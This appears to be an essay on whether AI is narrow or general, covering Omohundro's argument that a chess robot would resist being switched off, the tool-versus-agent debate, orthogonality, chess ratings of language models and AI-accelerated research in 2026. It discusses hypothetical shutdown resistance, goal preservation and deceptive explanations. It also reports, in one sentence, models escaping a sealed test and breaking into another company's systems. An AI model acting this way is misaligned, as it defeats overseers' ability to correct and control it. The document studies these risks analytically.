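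Good's definition holds up against the first part of this argument because it doesn't need a single scale. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity ranks above them however the activities are weighted. The rule about trade-offs is a more serious obstacle, but it applies to designs with the same resources, and a computer can fill a building while a brain has to fit inside a skull. An ordinary phone now plays better chess than Deep Blue did, and it can also translate a menu. A chip made today only for chess might beat the phone, as Kelly would predict, but Good's argument only requires a machine that beats people.

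*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), disputes that the line is sharp. Like Legg and Hutter, they judge general intelligence by the range of goals and environments a system can handle. But they argue that nobody has a neutral way to list and weigh them, and conclude that generality has many dimensions and that "there is no sharp break between the narrow and the general". People also fail in most environments, including the deep sea and interstellar space. They call AI "strange" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns people don't expect.

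Chilson and Schwitzgebel would therefore drop the familiar sequence from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. They also warn against judging a system by a single task. An image program that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has a blind spot, as people do with optical illusions, and a program that does well on an IQ test may still fail in everyday situations.

Their argument rules out a sharp boundary but doesn't change how the clearest cases are classified. They accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. A chess program can't find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car can't make a legal move when a chessboard is in front of its camera.

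The argument weakens the idea of an intelligence explosion more. A curve of rising intelligence needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. The model of repeated improvements, in which each gain is *r* times the one before, needs one too, because it counts ability in points. One fix is to count only ability at designing AI, for example by measuring how quickly a system can make a given program twice as efficient. The model then makes sense again, but it can't show whether the resulting machine would be any good at persuading people or running a factory.

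### Content or architecture?

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long blog debate about where general ability comes from and whether one machine could suddenly gain a great deal of it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the best ones to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

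Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. The team was many years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

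Hanson thought a machine's ability comes mostly from its content, the knowledge and methods it has accumulated. Many systems can each hold part of this content and exchange it. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, the design that lets a mind acquire content for itself. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people can learn physics and engineering, for which evolution never prepared them. He thought Engelbart had failed because his project lacked "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor can use its output to produce more. A better mouse helps a programmer a little without changing the programmer's brain.

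Hanson listed factors that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead of the rest, such as whether quality depends on a few crucial choices, whether early success makes later success easier, and whether rivals can copy what works. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several, but the two disagreed about how they applied to AI. If content matters most, a newcomer with a brilliant design starts far behind, and rivals soon copy the design. If architecture matters most, the newcomer's machine can quickly learn for itself what the others took decades to collect.

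This disagreement also affects how sharp the line between narrow and general systems can be. Hanson thinks a system gradually becomes general as people add enough content to it, while Yudkowsky thinks a program with the wrong design will stay narrow however much content people add.

The human brain is evidence for both views. A chimpanzee brought up by people doesn't learn algebra, so the design of the brain matters. But a person brought up without language or teaching wouldn't learn algebra either, and people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented it. The language models of the 2020s combine a fairly simple design with an enormous amount of human writing, and don't fit either view neatly.

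### The chess robot and its off switch

In March 2008, at the first AGI conference, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a chess-playing machine as his example of a dangerous AI. He had set out the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless engineers designed a chess robot very carefully, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. His main point, which he later condensed in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), was that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it cannot play when it is off.

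Suppose the robot chooses whatever action leads to the most games of chess over the next year, and expects to play 1,000 if it stays on. Someone reaches for the switch. The robot expects no more games if it does nothing, and 500 if it tries to block the person's hand, which would work half the time. It therefore tries to block the hand, though nobody gave it a desire to survive. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, applies the same reasoning to the goal itself. The robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

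Deep Blue never behaved like this, and nobody had to design it carefully to prevent it. Its search tree contained only legal chess moves, so it could not consider blocking someone's hand, however fast it searched. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, uses this point against Omohundro, arguing that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its designers defined, so more computing power can't make a chess program consider actions outside chess. The same post accepts that a military drone taught to play chess might kill its opponent, because its designers had already given it actions outside the game.

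The two sides describe different machines. Omohundro limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems and assumed that they could predict the effects of their actions on the world. His robot has a narrow goal, but its model of the world includes switches, hands and other computers. He also defined an "intelligent system" differently from Good's successors, as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal. His definition does not mention how many kinds of problem the system can solve.

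The robot has a reason to resist because it plans toward a goal. A program could answer questions on every subject and still have no reason to protect its switch if it did not choose its answers for their effect on future events. The breadth of the robot's knowledge determines how it can resist. It needs to know only a little to block a hand, but it would need to know a great deal to copy itself onto other computers and keep people from finding the copies.

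The period the goal covers also matters. If the robot's goal were only to finish the present game, it would gain at most one game by resisting, and it would gain nothing if it scored only the quality of its next move.

Omohundro also expected planning to lead to self-improvement, because a robot that improved its chess algorithms would play better from then on. But a system with a reason to improve itself may still be unable to, as EURISKO's failed attempts to rewrite its control procedure had shown. Omohundro's robot would need to be a good programmer, and playing chess would not teach it to program.

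### Could a general machine remain a tool?

If planning and breadth are separate properties, engineers might be able to build a machine with breadth but no goals. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this while explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. His example in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to take or ignore. The program has no goal that would be served by tricking the user into taking its advice.

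In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. The agent's next instruction is to carry out the action, while the tool's is to explain the action, its likely results and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and he expected the same of AGI. He also thought a tool would be much safer than an agent designed to have good values. He put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent experts had checked its goals.

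Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to program. The imagined planner has to understand what its user wants, predict the results of a plan, find good plans among far too many to check, and explain them. He returned to Deep Blue to show why explaining is hard. If someone asks Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If the planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check by hand that it works.

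Programmers could require explanations that people understand, but the planner would then choose its words for their effect on the listener. If it scored itself on how good the outcome was, a convincing falsehood might score better than the truth. Yudkowsky argued that the planner's builders would need much of the same safety research as the builders of an agent. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and he allowed that such a planner might be the best design.

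He also disputed that most software gives advice. Computers rearrange their memory without a user's approval, and factory robots move without a human worker approving each movement. People overlook this kind of software because it doesn't communicate with them.

Another objection is that people may be able to build tools but won't keep using them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents have an economic advantage because tools must wait for a human to approve each step. Suppose a trading program and its human supervisor each take one second per decision. Even an infinitely fast program would only cut the total from two seconds to one, while a rival that removed the supervisor would not have that one-second minimum.

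Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the human player mostly chose among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare openings. In chess, then, the human partner soon had little to add, although Yudkowsky had imagined in 1998 how powerful Kasparov would be with Deep Blue as part of his mind.

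Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A program that chooses which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also choose to only give advice when that is best, so it should never do worse than a tool.

This argument uses "action" very broadly. A medical program that decides which part of an X-ray to examine more closely is acting in Gwern's sense, but it isn't planning to change anything outside the computer. So good tools may need to make many internal choices without having the kind of goal that gives Omohundro's robot a reason to guard its off switch. The economic argument doesn't have this weakness, because customers who ask for a route usually want to get somewhere, and many would prefer a system that drives them there.

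A tool's own advice could also lead its owner to make it an agent. The short post *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan uses the available resources as effectively as possible, and that the AI is one of those resources. A very capable planner might therefore recommend that its owner let it carry out the plan.

Karnofsky had anticipated that people might build agents in a race for power, but replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore theories of safe goals too, so the remedy was to stop them. This is a reasonable criticism of the Singularity Institute's plans, but it accepts that people might turn tools into agents. In 2016, writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he recalled once thinking that the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few experts were worried. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers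 better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that by 2025 companies were openly building agents because customers wanted them.

### Self-improvement without a self

Karnofsky had also separated self-improvement from agency. He suggested that people could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, then stop and have a better tool. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a more detailed alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that AI research consists of many tasks, such as collecting data, designing networks, and training and testing them. Separate programs could take over these tasks one by one. Each better program would speed up work on the others, so the technology as a whole would improve itself even though no single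 program did.

Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. A person who needed a translation or a bridge design would use a program built for that task, and if none existed, another service would develop one. The collection would be general because it could keep adding abilities. Drexler treated agents as one kind of product the services could supply, and saw no need for an agent to run the whole process.

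In the model of repeated improvements, *r* could be close to zero for every program in Drexler's system but above 1 for the system as a whole. The chip simulators of the 1990s were part of a similar cycle, in which engineers supplied the ideas. Drexler's scheme would automate more and more of the engineers' tasks, while people continued to set the goals and monitor the results. He thought people could do this outside the fastest part of the research cycle, without slowing it much.

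Drexler also questioned whether greater intelligence brings broader goals. Omohundro had used a theorem from economics to argue that powerful systems will tend to act as if maximising a single measure of value. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would waste resources travelling in circles, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Drexler pointed out that even trivial agents can satisfy the theorem's conditions. A translation program can be perfectly consistent and know a great deal about the world, yet its task is finished once it has translated the document.

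Drexler's report includes a chapter on the remaining risks. Cheap, powerful services could help people with bad intentions, produce addictive products, or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. He thought researchers still had to study how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent. In a later passage, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, he wrote that he did not mean to disregard concerns about agents. His model shows that an intelligence explosion does not require an agent, but it does not rule out someone building one.

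These examples separate three properties: generality, agency (choosing actions to achieve goals in the world) and self-improvement.

| System | Generality | Agency | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No | Only within a game | No |
| EURISKO | Limited | Very little | Some, with Lenat's help |
| Omohundro's chess robot | Enough to act outside chess | Yes | It has a reason, but may lack the skill |
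| Karnofsky's tool AGI | Yes | No | Optional |
| Drexler's services | Yes, as a collection | In some products | Yes, as a collection |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Yes | Left open | Yes |

The early writers often treated these properties as if they came together. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to have all of them, and Vinge's word "awake" could suggest any of them. Good was more careful, since his argument requires only that the machine can design a better one, and he hoped it would be "docile". Deep Blue and the weather models of the time had none of the three properties in a form that mattered outside their own tasks, so the early writers could exclude these programs without deciding which property was essential. A system with only one or two of the properties would have required that decision.

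### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for AI extinction risk depends on conflating two kinds of intelligence. They reconstruct it as having two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The other is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal.

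Müller and Cannon accept the premise about control only for general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and reconsider it. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. They accept the orthogonality thesis only for "instrumental" intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal set by someone else. AlphaGo has this skill but can't consider anything outside the game. They see no reason why a machine that could do so would not question its goal too.

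Müller and Cannon imagine a descendant of AlphaGo. People who fear extinction from AI expect it to realise that it can't win at Go if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the system could have the first thought but not the second.

The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the line in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He distinguished being able to consider a thought from accepting it as true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether something matters more than Go, but it could judge the question only by its goal of winning, and by that standard nothing does. It would change its goal only if doing so served the goal it already had. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, which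 meets a stronger machine that cares about ecosystems. The stronger machine offers to keep a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip machine adopts its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip machine refuses. The paperclip machine agrees because more paperclips will survive if it does.

Häggström's reply makes the line less arbitrary than it looks. A machine with a better model of the world will make more predictions, such as that it can't win when it is switched off. But the claim that some things matter more than Go is a value judgement, and the machine could predict that an action would hurt people without giving that any weight.

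He admitted that this defence has a gap. If there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent machine can discover them, and if discovering them would make it act on them, then a superintelligent Go player would give up its plan. Häggström doubted that all three conditions hold, but he acknowledged that his argument was partly circular, because he had assumed that a machine can have a fixed final goal. He concluded that this uncertainty lowers the risk but does not remove it.

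Müller and Cannon are right that skill at reaching goals isn't enough to make a machine dangerous, since one that is superhuman only within the rules of Go threatens nobody. The only known example of general intelligence also supports their view, since people do revise their goals when they think about them. Häggström suggested that people may do this because they are confused about what they want, and that a machine might not be. Nobody could test this in 2021. He also described an intermediate possibility, pointed out to him by the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong, that reflection might lead machines towards a limited number of stable goals. Designers would then have to find out which of those goals were good for people, and start each machine close enough to one of them.

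## What became of the line when one method could learn many tasks?

AlphaGo had successors, but none could consider whether anything matters more than Go. The best known, AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, mastered three board games with a single learning method. Language models, which came a few years later, began with breadth rather than mastery of particular games. They could attempt almost any task that people can put into words, but many of them could not finish a game of chess without breaking the rules.

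### How AlphaZero learned

Deep Blue scored positions with a formula that people had written. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that uses a neural network instead. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a predicted result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To choose a move, the program tries out many continuations. It gives priority to moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. It tries promising moves more often, then picks its move according to how many trials each one got.

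The network's parameters start out random, and so does its play. The program plays a game against itself, using this search to choose moves for both sides. Training then brings the network's predictions of the result closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to the choices the search made.

Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent and predicted a result of +0.2, but the search used 60 per cent of its trials on that move and the side that played it went on to win. Training moves the 10 per cent towards 60 and the +0.2 towards +1. In the next game the search starts from slightly better guesses and finds better moves, which give the network better examples to copy.

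DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, after four hours of training. At shogi, or Japanese chess, it overtook the champion program Elmo in less than two hours. After eight hours it was better at Go than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The fully trained programs then played 100-game matches.

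| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish and 200 million for Deep Blue. Its search was too selective to be fairly called brute force, and Silver and colleagues thought it was arguably closer to how people search. If Deep Blue's method had been the reason people called it unintelligent, AlphaZero would have had a good claim to intelligence. But like Deep Blue, AlphaZero could not talk about the games it won.

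DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so skill in one game did not carry over to another. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The learning method was general, at least across board games, but each program it produced was narrow.

This outcome partly supports each side of the 1999 argument on the Extropians list. Bradbury, who had imagined two copies of Deep Blue improving by playing each other, was right that a machine could take over the thinking that Deep Blue's programmers had done. Yudkowsky had said that somebody would still have to program the ability to recognise a good idea, yet AlphaZero learned to recognise good positions, at least in chess, without that help. But Yudkowsky also said that such machines would have no ideas about anything except chess, and AlphaZero is evidence for that claim, which mattered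 most to the early writers.

People had also given AlphaZero the rules of each board game, which let a computer simulate the game perfectly and determine for certain who won. Few problems have such rules, and designing a better computer does not.

### Language models and chess

A large language model starts by learning to predict text. The network reads a passage, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and is then adjusted slightly to make the actual next one more likely. A network that has learned some French is better at predicting the end of a French sentence, and the same is true of program code and legal arguments. Developers then train the model further on conversations and on problems whose answers a computer can check. They don't have to treat translation, programming and law as separate tasks and build a network for each.

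Chess games are also part of the text, but the models learned chess badly from them. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Most could not beat it consistently, even though they could retrieve the board and a list of legal moves. "Reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, won 45 per cent of their games on average. The others won less than 1 per cent and lost 72 per cent because they failed to follow instructions, for example by repeatedly choosing an invalid action. OpenAI's o3 was the only model to win every game. At a lower setting, it earned a rating of about 758 against a chess engine, slightly above the average player.

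The newest figures are much higher. The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rates about 140 models and settings based on their games against one another and against engines of known strength.

| Model | Released | Rating | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1,643 | 99.6% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 92.9% |
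| o3 | April 2025 | 1,334 | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1,963 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2,178 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1,996 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1,867 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2,243 | 99.8% |

*Each model's rating is for the setting at which it did best. A player that picks legal moves at random has a rating of 400.*

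GPT-4 did worse than random play because of the rule on illegal moves. A model that proposes an illegal move gets a second try and forfeits the game if that is also illegal. A random player that picks only legal moves never loses this way. GPT-4's first attempt was illegal 13 per cent of the time. If its second try was just as likely to fail, it forfeited on about 1.7 per cent of its moves, which gave it only an even chance of getting through 40 moves.

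Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is roughly that of a strong club player, below a grandmaster's. The rating is based on only 13 games, so the model's true strength could be 200 points higher or lower. Slightly earlier results are already out of date. For example, *ChessArena* (2026) reports that none of 13 language models could beat an engine set to human amateur level, but more than a dozen models now rank above that engine.

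Progress in chess has also been erratic. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a rating of only about 500 at its highest setting, far below o3, which was a year older. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, remains the best model that doesn't reason before it moves. Chess skill is evidently a poor guide to a language model's other abilities, as it was to Deep Blue's.

Dedicated chess engines are still far ahead of language models. Stockfish's rating, according to the chess news site Chessdom, had already passed 3,700 when o3 won a tournament for language models in 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating comes from a different scale, but if the two were comparable, the model would score about one point in 4,000 games against Stockfish.

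One reason for the gap is that a language model evaluates far fewer positions than a chess engine. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes the models as relying on pattern recognition rather than Stockfish's kind of calculation. The written reasoning of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 models refers to pawn structure and king safety, much as a human player's notes would.

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a language model, Llama, that reached a rating of about 2,630 after training on chess, higher than that of most grandmasters. This suggests that the kind of network is not the main obstacle for general models. Their training data covers chess as one subject among many, and their developers have had little reason to make them good at it.

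Researchers at Princeton instead built a chess engine's network into a small language model called Queen, which uses the network's analysis of a position to write out a move and the reasons for it. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen has an Elo rating of 2,697, while the language model alone rates 514 and the engine's network alone rates 2,987. Queen is a modest version of the union that Yudkowsky imagined between Deep Blue and Kasparov. It can explain its moves, which Deep Blue couldn't, but it plays worse than the engine's network does alone.

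### General models that build narrow tools

A language model that plays chess poorly can still find a strong move by running Stockfish or writing its own engine.

By late 2026, general models were already improving specialised scientific software. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve working programs before a hidden test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solution on 86 of 100 tasks, and models from three other companies also beat it on some. Improving a working program is easier than designing one from nothing, but people have made most of the progress in chess engines and weather models this way.

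Chess engines and weather models are well suited to being improved by a language model because a computer can test each change automatically. A new version of an engine can play thousands of games against the old one, and a new weather model can forecast storms that have already happened. The language model has to understand how such programs work and learn from the results of its changes, but it doesn't have to be good at chess or forecasting.

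A narrow program made this way is still narrow, but knowing that it is "only a chess engine" no longer helps us much in judging what the system that made it can do.

### How much AI research does AI do?

The specialised program that matters most to Good's argument is the next AI model. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a commentary on one account of this work, reports that Claude could already match or beat people at writing code and running experiments, but that people were still better at judging which problems were worth the effort.

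Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half on everything else, and every project needs both. If AI wrote all her code instantly, she could still finish only twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used this kind of bottleneck to argue that a laboratory's code output can rise a lot while its research speed rises much less. This was his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

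In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure judgement separately from coding. The model being tested acts as a researcher, deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. The same second AI system always writes and runs the code. The eight tasks come from AI development and include choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. They tested 20 models, six times on each task, and recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions. They then compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

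The main score is the computing time an expert needs to reach a result divided by the time a model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, although with only eight tasks the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and have doubled every three months since then.

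This acceleration disappears when models are judged by the quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken. By that measure, they have improved steadily since 2023, doubling about every 15 months. Recent models reach a given result much sooner, which greatly helps a laboratory that is short of chips. It helps less if the laboratory's main problem is that no person or model can find a way to get a better result.

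Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the submissions for originality. Most of the better ones combined published methods, and none contained an important part that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so combining known methods was evidently the way to do well in 40 hours of computing on a fixed problem.

The experts had some advantages. The strongest began by repeating an experiment to see how much its result varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely did this. Real research also seldom comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

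TasteVal gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a good one. Other studies suggest that this is where people remain strongest:

- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with a leading political scientist's published work. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The researchers agreed with one another about 77 per cent of the time.

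These are matters of opinion as well as skill, since a model's answer may occasionally be right when it differs from the experts'. Still, a laboratory that let its models choose the research agenda in 2026 would have taken a considerable risk.

### Has AI made progress faster?

If AI does more of the research, AI models should improve faster. To test this at Anthropic, METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times.

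The estimate relies largely on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, possibly because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was.

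METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. If the rate of improvement has doubled, it would be roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

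Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In August it announced that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put the figure just below 2 and acknowledged that it might already be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

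Doubling the speed of progress is a large effect and the first good evidence that AI contributes substantially to its own improvement. It does not show that an intelligence explosion has started, because the speed might double once and then stay the same. One year of data from one company can't show whether *r*, in the model of repeated improvements, has reached 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into an existing forecasting model. The model's probability of a "taste-only singularity", a runaway driven by better research judgement alone, rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that judgement would improve as quickly in a large laboratory as it did on small tasks with quick, clear scores.

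### Are we "in the singularity"?

On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and predicted that it would be hugely positive for the world. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more worried. Brinsa reports that in September he urged AI companies to slow down, and that his first concern was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors.

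Altman spoke of the Singularity as something one can be in the middle of, which is closer to Kurzweil's period of rapid change than to Good's or Vinge's idea. His claim is at least arguable in Kurzweil's sense, but the main sense in the early literature requires machines more intelligent than people to take over the work of making progress. In 2026, people still chose most of the problems and started the training runs.

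*Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) rejects Altman's statement, arguing that current models can't make themselves smarter because their parameters stay fixed once training ends. Days before Altman's interview, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Riemer and Peter point out that the model responsible learned nothing from doing so. To get a smarter model, people have to start another training run with new data they have selected.

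They are right that the numbers stay fixed, but Good's argument doesn't require a machine to change itself. A model can design its successor without changing, just as an engineer can design a better computer without rewiring her own brain. The claim that people select the data is only partly true as of late 2026, since models now propose training data and design training experiments, sometimes more efficiently than experts. The strongest part of the objection is that people still start and direct the process. This is true of laboratories in 2026, but it gives no reason why they couldn't hand over more of the work.

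Riemer and Peter also object that intelligence has no single scale on which machines could pass people. The chess ratings illustrate this, since models that can prove new theorems still play like club players. But Good's definition doesn't depend on a single scale, so neither their objection nor Kelly's similar one applies to it.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) classifies generative AI, including language models, as narrow. It defines narrow AI as systems that focus on precise tasks and lack versatility, and its examples include chess and text processing. That definition no longer fits a model that can write scientific software, design experiments and play chess reasonably well, and "text processing" is hardly one task when the text can be a proof, a contract or a computer program. The paper also states that no existing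 architecture showed a capacity for autonomous self-improvement. This was still true a year later, but METR's findings would contradict it without the word "autonomous".

Even if the newest models aren't narrow, they may not be AGI. They come close to Goertzel and Pennachin's description of systems that solve many kinds of complex problems in many contexts. OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is harder to meet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. One institute's work is a small sample, but models that fall short there are unlikely to outperform people in most jobs.

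Good's definition is stricter still, because it requires a machine to surpass every human at every intellectual activity. A machine that plays chess only as well as a strong club player does not meet it, unless the machine is allowed to run a chess engine such as Stockfish.
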